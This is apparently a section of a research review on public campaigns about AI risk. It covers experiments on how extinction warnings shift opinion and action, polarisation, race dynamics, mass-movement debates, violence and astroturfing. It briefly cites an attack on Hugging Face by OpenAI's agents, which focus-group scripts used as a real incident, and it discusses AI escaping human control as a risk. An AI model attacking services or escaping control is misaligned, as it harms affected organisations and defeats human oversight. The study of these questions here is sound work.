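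Congress had passed no broad AI law by early December. In June, a Republican and a Democrat in the House published a draft that would override state AI laws for three years (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). A September Senate draft would also override state laws, but it would impose a duty of care on AI companies and let the government stop the release of unsafe models (Stan, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, 2026). Each network would get part of what it wants from the Senate draft. Negotiators wrote that draft before the election, so the results can't have influenced it.

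Democrats won control of Congress, and the new members take their seats in January 2027. In *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, Smith (2026) expects state laws to keep differing but thinks a federal standard and tougher oversight are possible.

The local votes restrict data center construction but don't regulate AI models. A company that can't build in one Ohio town can train the same model elsewhere, although enough refusals could make computing power scarcer and slow the whole industry.

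## Experiments on what AI warnings do to opinion

Few of the 2026 election advertisements warned voters about the dangers of AI itself, and nobody randomised who saw the ones that did. Experiments can avoid both problems. Researchers have shown people articles, headlines, stories and scripts about the risks of AI, and the better studies included a control group that saw none. Many of the studies are small, and several come from groups with a stake in the answer, but they are the most direct evidence on whether a warning about AI can change people's opinions.

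### A frightening article and a hopeful one

For her master's dissertation at Oxford, Johanna Roniger randomly assigned 1,200 Americans to a control group or to one of three groups that each read a different article. All three articles said that AI was advancing quickly and that future systems could cause a catastrophe if someone misused them or they got out of control. The fearful version covered only these risks. The hopeful version emphasised promising efforts to reduce them, and the mixed version moved from fear to hope.

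The fearful article raised perceived risk the most and the hopeful one the least. On a seven-point scale, 9% of those who read the fearful article gave the risk of extinction the highest score, compared with 2% of the control group. They were also a third as likely as the control group to give it the lowest score. Readers found the fearful article less credible than the others, which seems to have limited its effect.

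The fearful article also raised support for a six-month pause in some AI development the most. People who felt afraid were more likely to favour a pause, and people who felt hopeful were less likely to. The latter makes sense, because someone who has just read that researchers are making progress on the risks has less reason to want a pause.

Roniger also asked whether a federal agency should regulate AI the way the Food and Drug Administration approves medicines. All three articles raised support relative to the control group. Support was highest after the hopeful article, but the differences between the three were too small to rule out chance. With only about 300 people in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a real difference of several percentage points.

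Fear was also associated with support for regulation, so the hopeful article must have had some other advantage. Roniger found that its readers were more confident that regulation would work and thought the article more credible. In Kim Witte's terms, the hopeful article came closest to including an efficacy message. But Roniger measured confidence in regulation rather than randomising it, so people who already wanted an agency may have been more willing to say it would work.

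The articles had small effects on people's plans. Readers of the fearful and hopeful articles were somewhat more likely than the control group to say they would look up the risks or talk about them in the next six months. Roniger calls the study highly imperfect and says she tested too many things without firm hypotheses. She also used only one article for each tone, so some other difference between the texts could explain part of the results.

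### Whether extinction crowds out present harms

Some critics argue that warnings about extinction distract people from harm that AI is already doing, such as biased decisions and deepfakes. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested this in three experiments between February and June 2024, with 9,300 American and 1,500 British participants. One group saw five news headlines with short introductions about extinction, a second saw five about present harms, and a third saw five about the benefits of AI. A control group saw none.

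The extinction headlines raised people's rating of AI's capability to cause a catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and by 0.25 points in the third. These shifts are about five times as large as the average effect of a 2016 campaign advertisement on opinion of a candidate, also measured on a five-point scale. This gives some support to the idea that people are easier to persuade about an unfamiliar technology than about a famous politician. But the comparison is rough, because learning what a machine might do is different from coming to like or dislike someone.

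Hoes and Gilardi found no consistent sign that extinction warnings distract people from AI's present harms. In the second experiment, people who read the extinction headlines rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, but this result narrowly missed statistical significance after correction for multiple tests. There was no such drop in the third and largest experiment. Participants thought present harms were more likely than a catastrophe, whichever headlines they had seen.

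Respondents also rated the impact of a catastrophe about the same as that of present harms, so many of them may not have been picturing the end of humanity when they answered. Campaigners who think people only need to be told that extinction is possible may be wrong to assume that everyone already understands how bad it would be.

These experiments studied individual readers. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research on AI risks, points out that they don't show whether talk of extinction draws funding, expertise or regulators' attention away from present harms.

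### An hour with a sympathetic audience

In March 2026 Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, spoke at Harvard for 13 minutes about the book he co-wrote, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics there, then questioned him for 35 minutes, raising the main counterarguments, and the audience asked questions for another 13 minutes. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports the answers of the 89 people, out of about 180 present, who completed a survey both before and after the event.

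The survey asked how likely AI was to cause human extinction or something similarly permanent and severe if companies carried on largely unimpeded. The median answer rose from 50% to 70%, but this overstates the change because people chose from seven ranges, and the median could only jump between the midpoints of those ranges. The average rose from 50.5% to 56.9%, and 54 of the 89 people did not change their answer.

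People who had heard only a little about the subject changed their estimates the most, with nine of the 15 raising them and none lowering them. Of the ten who called themselves experts, two lowered their estimates and none raised them.

Before the talk, 93% of the audience already agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, compared with 70% of American voters in a 2023 poll and about 40% of Harvard undergraduates in 2024. The study had no comparison group. Attendees may also have felt some pressure to agree with the speaker, who is a co-author of the study. During the event, someone raised objections and Soares answered them, which an advertisement has no time for.

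In a much shorter pilot by Noah Wilson, 79% of participants said they were more concerned after about three minutes of material on catastrophic risks. This is even weaker evidence, because people who have just read a warning can easily guess which answer the researcher expects.

### Which harms make people willing to act

Social Change Lab, a British organisation that studies social movements, was more interested in action than belief. In a funding proposal on Manifund, a website for financing projects, it describes a "mobilization gap" in which most people tell pollsters they want stronger rules on AI, but few join a campaign for them.

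A randomised trial published in March 2026 measured how willing 3,467 British adults were to act after reading about harms from AI. On an index of the results, environmental harm scored 100, job losses 58, damage to relationships 38 and human extinction 14, the lowest score. The index compares the harms with one another, so a score of 14 does not mean that 14% of readers would act.

More than a quarter of the participants signed a real petition for AI regulation. Signing is better evidence than a stated intention, although it takes a few seconds and the participants were already thinking about AI. The total combines people who read about different harms, so it doesn't show which harm produced the most signatures.

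Anger was the only emotion that predicted action. People were also readier to act against harm that was already happening, and harm to others they felt responsible for. A planned data centre gives people a company to be angry with and a deadline for objecting. This may help explain why environmental harm came first and why American towns voted so heavily against data centres that November. But the trial did not randomise anger, and people who were already politically active may simply have been angrier. Roniger found that both fear and hope predicted plans to read and talk about AI, activities that take less effort than campaigning.

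Trippenbach and colleagues used a different method in another country and also found that extinction came last. In October 2025 they tested 18 short messages, three on each of six themes, on 1,063 Americans. Each person answered 15 questions. Every question showed four of the messages, and people picked the one most likely and the one least likely to make them do something such as sign a petition or contact a representative.

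Jobs scored highest, followed by children and then weapons of mass destruction. Extinction scored lowest overall and was last or second to last in most demographic groups, though 18- to 24-year-olds ranked it fourth. The test didn't include environmental harm, the theme that did best in Britain, so it can't confirm that result.

A forced ranking has no control group, so it shows which message people prefer but not whether any of the messages would make people act or be better than no message. People can also misjudge what will persuade them. The researchers' own focus groups raise a doubt about jobs, the winning theme. Participants cared a great deal about jobs but rarely connected them with politics, and often thought retraining was their own responsibility.

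Trippenbach and colleagues have an interest in the result. Trippenbach and one co-author work for the Seismic Foundation, a non-profit that uses media campaigns to create urgency about AI. The others work for Blue State, a campaign agency, and the Centre for Future Generations, a think tank. They want laws that would reduce the risk of extinction, but they think the best way to get them is to talk about something else.

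### Three proposed barriers

They give three reasons why extinction is a hard subject for a public campaign. People avoid reminders of their own death, and may respond to them by becoming defensive or clinging to their existing views. People also underestimate exponential growth, so a forecast of AI improving itself faster and faster feels unrealistic. Finally, people engage more easily with information they can relate to their own lives, and nobody has experienced an AI takeover.

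All three come from research on other subjects, and Trippenbach and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has directly shown that they operate in warnings about AI. The first is hard to reconcile with Roniger's experiment, in which the most frightening article raised perceived risk the most. However, her participants had agreed to read the article, while a television viewer can look away. The second could explain why people doubt that the danger is close, but not why someone who accepts the danger would still do nothing.

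The third has the most support. Google searches for "AI regulation" stayed near zero after researchers and company heads signed the 2023 statement on extinction. They rose in August 2025, when news outlets reported the suicide of a 16-year-old who had confided in a chatbot. Searches are a poor measure of political commitment, but the difference is large.

An experiment with stories supports the same conclusion. In *If trying to communicate about AI risks, make it vivid*, Tabi Ward and colleagues gave 1,794 people in the United States, Britain and Australia a short story about biased facial recognition, deepfakes, a harmful chatbot or the design of chemical weapons. One version of each story followed a single victim, and the other used statistics to show the scale of the problem. Concern rose after every story, and they recommend vivid stories, ideally with an identifiable victim. They add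 that vividness can go too far, and suggest that the television series *Chernobyl* may have done so in its effect on opinion of nuclear power.

### Present harms first, then a real incident

If people respond to harms they can picture, a campaign could begin with those and then move to catastrophe. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) reports on two rounds of focus groups, in July and August, that tested this approach. In a dial test, participants turn a dial as they listen to a script, so researchers can see which lines they like. Engagious ran separate groups for conservative men, conservative women, liberal men and liberal women.

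The script that worked with all four started with current problems, including jobs, data centres and harm to children. It then described the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents, and only then warned that people could use AI to cause a catastrophe or seize control, or that AI could become a threat by itself. It ended with specific rules.

The script in the first round mentioned no real incident. It argued that people should worry because Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who run AI companies, had said so. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. When the second script replaced the three executives with the Hugging Face attack, participants found catastrophic risks much more believable. Most of them had never heard of the attack, so Seth Herd's argument that MIRI's film could remind people of it would not have applied to them, at least in August.

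The attack alone might not explain the improvement. Between rounds, Engagious also replaced the claim that AI makes people dumber, which users did not believe about themselves, with the claim that AI is dehumanising. It also acknowledged in the new script that the risks sounded like science fiction. The published summary gives neither the number of participants nor their scores, so the result is best treated as a promising idea to test in a larger experiment.

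Participants supported all six proposed policies, whether or not they worried about catastrophe. The policies were government testing of AI systems, mandatory incident reporting, a way to turn off AI in a crisis, tighter export controls on chips, freedom for states to pass safety laws if Congress did nothing, and more say for citizens over data centres. Conservatives preferred these measures to the general idea of "more regulation" because they distrusted bureaucracy. Some liberals doubted that government would enforce the rules competently. Both doubts are about whether regulation would work, which was also what seemed to matter in Roniger's experiment.

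Engagious also tested an opposing script that promised dramatic advances in health, food production and the economy. It did badly, and people didn't believe it. But a company fighting a bill probably wouldn't rely on such promises. The food industry beat GM labels by warning about grocery bills, and the AI industry could warn that regulation would let China win. Some of the conservative men already worried that nothing would bind China if the United States restrained itself, although most of them supported a binding international agreement.

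### Why the results seem to conflict

A frightening article about catastrophe increased support for a pause more than a hopeful one did, but messages about extinction came last in both tests of what makes people act. These results are compatible because believing in a risk, supporting a rule and taking action are different outcomes. A person can accept that AI might end humanity, support a pause in a survey and never think about it again. In Roniger's experiment, there were clear effects on people's beliefs but only small ones on their plans.

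The studies also made different comparisons. The studies by Roniger and by Hoes and Gilardi compared a warning with no warning, while the British trial and the American ranking compared extinction with other harms. An extinction message can be more effective than no message but less effective than one about electricity and water.

The evidence suggests that messages about nearer harms are better at getting large numbers of people to act. Two studies using different methods support this, and no experiment has found the reverse. This doesn't settle the dispute with ControlAI, which campaigns only on extinction because it expects people with other worries to accept weaker laws. Trippenbach and colleagues argue that anger about chatbots and suicide could lead to testing before release, independent audits, legal liability and protection for whistleblowers, all of which would also help prevent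 a catastrophe. They admit that it could instead lead only to age limits and content warnings, which might calm the public without making regulators any more capable. They also warn that entrenched interests could dismiss the concern as a moral panic.

No published experiment tests which of these is more likely. A researcher could recruit people with messages about jobs, children or extinction, and ask each group months later whether they would accept a chatbot law instead of a ban on superintelligence. The petition in the British trial called for AI regulation in general, so signing it doesn't show whether someone wants a ban or would settle for a labeling requirement.

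The best message therefore depends on which law campaigners want. Those who want testing and incident reports may not need to convince anyone about extinction, since people in the dial tests supported these measures anyway. An international ban on superintelligence would be much harder to justify to someone who thinks the worst outcome is unemployment. Hoes and Gilardi's results suggest that campaigners could add a warning about extinction to a message about present harms without making people care less about those harms.

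### Has concern about losing control of AI fallen?

Besides experiments, some advocates who oppose extinction messages cite the Seismic Foundation for the claim that public concern about losing control of AI fell from 67% to 36% in two years despite the warnings. But Trippenbach and colleagues, two of whom work for Seismic, wrote in November 2025 that this concern was "holding steady" at around 60%. They cited several polls, including Seismic's own and a 2023 British government survey.

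The steady figure is more credible. Seismic questioned about 2,000 people in each of five countries in June 2025, and one survey can't show a two-year trend. A fall from 67% to 36% would have to come from comparing the survey with an earlier poll, and a change in the question or the countries could produce a drop that large even if nobody had changed their mind. Seismic Foundation's *On the Razor's Edge* (2025), which announced the survey's results, doesn't list such a fall among the main findings, and that would have been a striking omission.

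Other polls are mixed, and some suggest that worry about AI in general has declined. Neither trend would be strong evidence about the effect of extinction warnings, because people were also getting used to AI during those years. All these figures predate the Hugging Face attack.

### A field experiment that could settle more

Almost everyone in these studies had agreed to pay attention. Most saw one message, usually in writing, and answered questions straight afterwards. Only the Harvard audience and the focus groups heard an opposing case. A real campaign repeatedly shows a short video to people who are waiting to watch something else, its opponents reply, and the vote may be a year away. Social Change Lab's proposal listed this difference as one way its project could fail, since messages that work in a controlled setting may not mobilise anyone outside it.

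A group that already plans to buy advertising could run a better test by randomly assigning areas to different advertisements. One set of areas would get advertisements about extinction, a second would get advertisements about jobs and children, a third would get the sequence that worked in the dial tests, and the rest would get an unrelated advertisement. In half the areas, researchers would add the industry's likely reply about cost and China.

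Researchers would survey the same people before the campaign, a week after it and again six months later, using surveys that appeared unrelated to the advertisements. The questions would cover belief in the risk, support for a particular bill and the importance of AI compared with other issues. Legislators' offices could count the calls and emails from each area.

An advocacy group can randomise its own advertising without giving up the campaign. *Tell don't ask* (Shreedhar, Hinton and Thomas-Walters, 2026) reports a randomised trial, run with the protest group Extinction Rebellion, of Facebook advertisements that reached more than 350,000 users in Birmingham, Oxford and Cardiff. According to LSE's *New insights on how climate movements can use social media* (2026), the advertisements promoted local climate events with either an urgent instruction or a polite invitation, and the researchers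 also varied the pictures.

Another British project measured political results. *How the People’s Emergency Briefing turns environmental concern into civic action* (2026), from the climate research centre CAST, evaluated community screenings of a 50-minute film about climate and nature. In constituencies with more screenings, more people signed a petition. Each extra screening was associated with 17% higher odds that the local MP would sign the campaign's parliamentary call in a given week, so five screenings were associated with roughly double the odds. But local volunteers organised the screenings, and MPs in places with keen volunteers might have faced more pressure anyway. Choosing the locations at random would remove that doubt.

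The main obstacle is sample size. To reliably detect a 2-point rise in support, researchers would need answers from about 10,000 people in each group. To detect a 1-point rise, they would need about 40,000 in each. These figures assume that researchers assign individuals at random and question each person once. Assigning whole areas would require more people, while questioning the same people before and after would require fewer. The advertising would be fairly cheap. At $9 per thousand views, the average price in ControlAI's plan, showing an advertisement ten times to each of a million people would cost $90,000, about 1% of the maximum FLI said it might spend on "Protect What's Human".

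## Could public warnings about AI backfire?

A randomised trial could show whether an advertisement about AI reduces viewers' support for what it promotes. It would miss later harm, such as one party turning against a cause after the other adopts it, or a government responding to a warning by deciding to build the technology first. Critics of AI campaigns, some of whom want strict regulation, have raised both possibilities. They also argue that talk of danger helps to sell AI, and that a mass movement would demand the wrong rules. These objections apply to books, speeches and protests as much as to paid advertisements. Another objection, that funded campaigns make real public support look bought, applies to advertising in particular.

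### Will AI divide the parties?

Felix de Simone works for PauseAI US, which campaigns to pause development of the most advanced AI. In Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?*, he says that climate change has become politically polarized in the United States and that his movement must avoid this "at all costs". Most voters know little about a new technology, so they follow politicians they trust and distrust whatever the other side promotes. If prominent Democrats warn about AI, Republicans may start to doubt the warnings.

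The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) surveyed 1,007 likely voters in June 2026 and found little sign of such a split. In the survey, 84% of Democrats and 83% of Republicans agreed that companies should not build AI smarter than humans until they can show that they control it. People readily agree with statements like this, but the answers were similar when a question included an objection to each option: 82% of Democrats and 77% of Republicans preferred mandatory safety standards to no regulation. The widest gap was 11 points, on export controls, which Republicans favoured more. The survey included only about 340 Republicans, so most of the gaps were too small to distinguish from zero. Members of Congress were further apart, at least on data centres.

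In *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue*, Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026) tested whether political argument would polarize voters. In October and early November 2024, they surveyed 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy. Some read an optimistic, pessimistic or balanced statement by an invented politician about what AI and automation would do to the economy. A control group read no statement. Participants could then say whether they would sign an optimistic, a pessimistic or a balanced petition on Change.org.

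The pessimistic statement raised the share who wanted politicians to intervene by 6.7 percentage points, and the optimistic one lowered it by 2.6. The statements mostly weakened people's existing views. The optimistic one, for example, reduced demand for intervention only among people who had started out pessimistic. The effects did not differ significantly by political ideology. When the researchers surveyed 2,991 of the participants again about two months later, the effects on policy views had disappeared.

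Battiston and colleagues conclude that politicizing AI reduces both polarization and people's willingness to act, but both findings are narrower than that. Polarization here means choosing one of the more extreme petitions over the balanced one, not a gap between parties. Willingness to sign fell by about three points after the optimistic and balanced statements. The pessimistic statement, the closest of the three to a campaign warning, had no significant effect on signing.

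The experiment also left out the factor that worries de Simone, because the politician was fictitious and participants didn't know which real party stood behind the argument. The statements were about jobs, so the results don't show how people would react to a politician who warned of extinction.

### What happened with climate change

Al Gore, a Democratic former vice president, became the best-known American campaigner on climate change with his 2006 film *An Inconvenient Truth*. Two years later his Alliance for Climate Protection launched the "We" campaign, planning to spend $300 million over three years and recruit 10 million people to press for new laws. The New York Times' *Gore Group Plans Ad Blitz on Global Warming* (2008) reported that the group had raised about half the money. A marketing professor told the newspaper that the full budget should be ten times as large, because Coca-Cola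 and Pepsi each spent over $1 billion a year promoting soft drinks.

The advertisements tried hard to avoid both despair and party politics. They concentrated on the remedy for the threat the film had described, and Time noted that there was "nary a polar bear" in them. One series put political opponents together on a couch, including the conservative preacher Pat Robertson with the civil rights activist Al Sharpton, and the Republican Newt Gingrich with the Democrat Nancy Pelosi. Another showed Americans building a wind turbine.

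When Gore's climate advertisements launched, The New York Times reported that the public was already deeply split by party, so the campaign didn't create the divide, but it didn't close it either. About 1.5 million people had joined by the 2008 election campaign, but voters were more worried about petrol prices, and Gingrich had spent the summer calling for more oil drilling. Gore may have been part of the problem. According to The Christian Science Monitor's *Gore launches climate change ad campaign*, no two words annoyed climate sceptics more than his name.

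Public opinion research gives some support to that idea. Merkley and Stecula (2020), in *Party Cues in the News*, combined nearly 200 polls taken between 1986 and 2014 with an analysis of news coverage. They argue that Republicans became more sceptical of climate change partly in reaction to hearing Democratic leaders talk about it. Their survey experiment with 3,000 Americans gave further evidence that such cues cause doubt. Tesler (2017), in *Elite Domination of Public Doubts About Climate Change (Not Evolution)*, found that conservatives' news consumption strongly predicted their doubts about climate change but not about evolution, which suggests that they learned to doubt climate change from political debate.

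In *Naming the Problem* (2013), the political scientist Theda Skocpol puts more of the blame on conservative leaders. Conservative organisations had worked for years against limits on carbon emissions. In 2010, Tea Party activists and donors helped to defeat several Republicans in primaries, including Mike Castle, who had supported a bill to cap emissions and let companies trade permits. Other Republicans changed their positions in response. Representative Fred Upton, who wanted to chair the House energy committee, disowned his earlier statements that climate change was a serious problem. The bill died in the Senate that July, even though environmental groups had spent $394 million on climate and energy policy in 2009 and their opponents $259 million, according to *In cap and trade fight, environmentalists had spending edge over opponents* (2011).

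These accounts are compatible. Merkley and Stecula explain changes in what voters believed, while Skocpol explains why Republican politicians stopped compromising. George Marshall, a lifelong environmentalist, accepts part of each in the Breakthrough Institute's *Learning to Speak Across the Climate Divide*. He thinks Merkley and Stecula overstate the influence of party leaders and understate that of the oil companies and think tanks that spread doubt. But he admits that campaigners took little interest in conservatives' concerns. He says that by attaching climate change to every other progressive cause, they signalled that the issue belonged to people who already shared their values.

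If the climate research is a guide, how far the parties divide over AI will depend more on who gives the warnings than on how frightening they are. AI campaigners still have allies on the left and the right. In 2025, the conservative broadcaster Steve Bannon and the Republican senator Marsha Blackburn helped defeat a proposed ban on state AI laws, and in February 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders met MIRI's leaders. Advertisers can choose presenters from both parties, as Gore did, but they can't control which politicians later adopt the cause.

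### Warnings that speed up the race

For years, many researchers who worried about AI avoided publicity because they feared it would start a race to build the technology. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* argues for a broad public movement but concedes that this fear "wasn't paranoid". Nick Bostrom's 2014 bestseller *Superintelligence*, which set out how advanced AI could destroy humanity, helped motivate the founding of OpenAI. Such a warning combines the claim that the technology will be immensely powerful with the claim that nobody may be able to control it. An ambitious reader can accept the first claim but assume that the second applies only to less careful people.

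Some readers of ControlAI's plan to ban superintelligence have made the same argument about governments. They say politicians want power, so a minister who understands what AI could do may want it as a weapon.

ControlAI replies that the founders of the AI companies did what people in their jobs usually do. Sam Altman, an entrepreneur, started a company, and Anthropic's Dario Amodei, an AI researcher, kept doing AI research. Democratic governments spread decisions among many people who respond to colleagues, voters and the news, and ControlAI expects this arrangement to favour caution if enough of those people understand the risk. It also argues that nobody gains power by building a machine that escapes control, which is one reason it insists on talking specifically about extinction.

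The history of nuclear weapons makes this reply only partly convincing. In 1939 Albert Einstein signed a letter warning President Roosevelt that Germany might build an atomic bomb, and the letter helped start the American effort to build one, even though Roosevelt led a democracy. Public opinion later helped get the test ban through the Senate, but by then both superpowers had large arsenals.

However, Einstein's letter was private, as are ControlAI's meetings with politicians. Voters who see an advertisement can't start a weapons programme, so advertising probably adds less to this risk than briefing ministers does. The objection has also weakened with time. Bostrom's book may have persuaded some readers that AI was worth building, but the companies and governments now investing heavily in it already believe that. Today, warnings are more likely to speed up AI development through rivalry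 with China, because politicians who want to win that race can use the same frightening facts as those who want to stop it.

### Danger as a sales pitch

The warnings may also help AI companies commercially. Serazio (2026), in *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch*, argues that firms with enormous valuations need investors to believe they are selling the most powerful technology in history, and that warnings about AI wiping out civilisation encourage this belief. He adds that a technology this powerful would also seem able to handle routine work such as email.

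Serazio, who teaches communication at Boston College, was responding to Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher whose resignation post had spread widely the month before. Coxon wrote that people building AI sincerely believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, and that this was not a marketing stunt. Serazio argues that a sincere warning can still work as advertising, even if no one intends it to. He points out that industry figures called for a pause in March 2023, and that hundreds of billions of dollars of further investment followed.

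That sequence is weak evidence, because investors had also seen the products improve and attract customers. Serazio's own research suggests the opposite. He studied more than 70 AI commercials and found that they promoted efficiency and help with running a business. If danger sold AI, companies would presumably put more of it in their paid advertisements. Anthropic's World Cup commercial did include it, but according to ControlAI, Anthropic's head of growth has said the company tries to make its messages softer and "less over the top".

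The argument that warnings help AI companies may hold better for investors than for customers. Customers have little reason to want a chatbot that might kill them, but investors may discount the risk and take a warning as a sign that the technology will be enormously powerful. Even advocacy groups with nothing to sell could help the companies this way, much as Elon Musk said that Dan O'Dowd's Super Bowl advertisement had promoted Tesla. But a campaign that made a ban or costly regulation more likely would give investors a reason to sell. An experiment could measure both effects by asking people how they would invest after seeing a warning with or without a proposed law.

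### What a mass movement would ask for

In *Don't Build An AI Safety Movement* (September 2025), the policy writer Anton Leicht accepts that advanced AI is dangerous and that the public wants regulation. He thinks a popular movement would waste that support, because it would have to simplify its message and then couldn't change its demands.

Researchers don't yet know which rules would work best, and the best choice changes as the technology does. Leicht gives the example of a rule covering any model that takes more than about 10²⁵ calculations to train. This threshold made sense when developers improved models mainly by training them with more computing power, but it misses improvements that come from letting a finished model calculate for longer before it answers. A small group of experts can drop an outdated demand quickly, but Leicht expects a mass movement to see dropping it as betrayal.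 He compares such a movement to Britain's Leave campaign, which united people with very different grievances behind a single demand and couldn't transfer their support to anything else.

A movement also needs to know whether it is making progress. Road-safety campaigners could measure theirs by the number of deaths as they moved from seat belts to speed limits, but nobody can observe a fall in the risk of extinction. Some apparent victories might make things worse. If companies stopped releasing their most advanced models but kept using them internally, campaigners might celebrate while outsiders could no longer observe the most dangerous systems.

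Leicht expects more popular grievances to fill the gap, such as hostility to big companies or worries about the environment. Schneier and Sanders (2026), in *AI Data Centers and the Concentration of Wealth*, see a similar pattern in the opposition to data centres. They welcome its appeal across party lines but worry that it distracts from AI companies' power.

Commentators disagree about whether anger about data centres is really about AI. Yglesias (2026), in *I’m not convinced the “A.I. backlash” is real*, argues that opponents care about local effects. Brookings' *Data center backlash signals a fight over AI power* (2026) describes the local fights as a proxy for wider anxiety about jobs and daily life. The AI Policy Institute's poll offers some evidence for the second view. In that poll, 57% of voters chose to ban a local data centre when the alternative was to allow it with no AI rules.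 Only 38% chose a ban when the AI systems inside would be subject to safety, transparency and job-protection rules, although these rules would do nothing about noise, water or electricity bills. People who live close to a construction site might answer differently.

Supporters of a broad movement reply that the expert approach has already had its chance. President Trump cancelled the Biden administration's AI order, which safety advocates had helped obtain, and the European Union has delayed parts of its AI law. Alex McCoy of the advocacy group Humans First told Transformer that Congress will act on AI in any case, and that the groups that show up will decide what the law says. He thinks the safety community can't match the industry's money unless it joins people who are angry about jobs, surveillance or their children. A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *AI safety needs a different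 kind of movement*, proposes opposition to the concentration of power as the common cause and recommends recruiting in unions and churches.

The coalition McCoy wants would still need a shared demand. Cathy Rogers of Social Change Lab told Transformer that the climate movement can include very different groups because they all want to limit warming. She wasn't sure that striking screenwriters, neighbours of data centres and extinction-risk researchers could find a similar common aim. The coalition could also repeat the mistake Marshall describes if its list of causes makes conservatives feel that they don't belong.

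ControlAI responds by sticking to one demand, a ban on superintelligence, which is simple enough for a movement and wouldn't need revising with each new model. Lawyers would still have to define superintelligence, though, and that definition could become outdated as quickly as a computing threshold. The public may also want something less strict. In the AI Policy Institute's poll, 66% of voters chose mandatory standards, while 21% chose a ban on any system more powerful than today's until research proves it safe. ControlAI's ban would be narrower, so the poll doesn't directly measure support for it.

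### Violence and guilt by association

Leicht also predicted that opponents would use a movement's worst members against everyone who worries about AI. On 10 April 2026, someone threw a petrol bomb at Sam Altman's house in San Francisco. Police arrested a 20-year-old man who had written online about extinction risk and had reportedly posted 34 messages in PauseAI's public chat group. PauseAI condemned the attack. Naughton (2026) recounts in *Tech bros, beware* that an Indianapolis councillor woke to 13 gunshots the same month and found a note on his doorstep reading "No data centers".

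Officials have since made the connection that Leicht feared. US intelligence documents warn of "anti-tech violent extremist activity" against data centres, and Jacobin's *Critics of AI Aren’t Anti-Tech Extremists* (2026) argues that such language is a way to silence peaceful critics. But the violence does not seem to have reduced public support for the cause much. Two months after the attack on Altman's house, more than four in five voters still told the AI Policy Institute they wanted Congress to deal with the risk of losing control of AI.

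It is also unclear whether extinction warnings make violence more likely. Someone who believes that everyone will die may decide that almost anything is justified. But Transformer points out that decades of dire climate warnings have not led to the attacks on oil executives that one might expect, and suggests that political organising gives angry people something better to do. As far as the note shows, the Indianapolis gunman was angry about data centres rather than extinction.

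Disruptive but non-violent protest can even help moderates. Insulate Britain's activists made themselves unpopular by blocking major roads, yet Social Change Lab credits them with drawing attention to home insulation and helping more moderate groups win policy changes. Leicht accepts that this can happen when the public sees radical and moderate groups as separate, but doubts it would in AI safety, where the same donors might fund both. The Center for AI Safety, which organised the 2023 extinction statement, showed one way to keep a distance when it parted ways with its new director of public engagement, John Sherman, after clips emerged of him saying that the "proper reaction" to the AI race was to burn down the labs. Sherman said he regretted the words and had meant that people would want to shut the labs down.

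### Support that looks bought

The objection most relevant to advertising is that paid campaigns can make public opposition look bought. In 2025, 99 senators voted to remove the proposed ban on state AI laws from a bill. Leicht argues that they did so because the opposition looked like a genuine grassroots revolt. If a funded campaign had come first, supporters of the ban could have called the revolt astroturf, a paid campaign disguised as a spontaneous one. He says that senior Trump administration officials already track who funds AI safety groups and dismiss much of the advice they can trace to major donors.

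Some campaigners told Leicht that this doesn't matter, because a vote counts regardless of what persuaded the voter. He answers that legislators care about 5,000 committed activists mainly as a sign of what many other people think, and that activists recruited by a donor are a poor sign of that. The same reasoning would apply to the emails ControlAI hopes to generate with advertising. A legislator who knows that advertising prompted the emails may take them less seriously than a smaller number of spontaneous letters.

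Leicht would prefer separate groups to speak for particular constituencies on narrow issues. His model is Encode, which presents itself as a voice for young people and has worked on laws against child sexual abuse material. "Protect What's Human" is closer to this approach than a campaign about extinction because it features families and workers, but a single large institute paid for it.

Disclosing who pays for a campaign may reduce suspicion of astroturfing, which depends on hiding the sponsor. Independent polls can also show that support exists beyond the people a campaign has recruited. So far, it has been easier to accuse the industry of buying support, and its money became an argument against the candidate it backed in South Carolina's Senate race.
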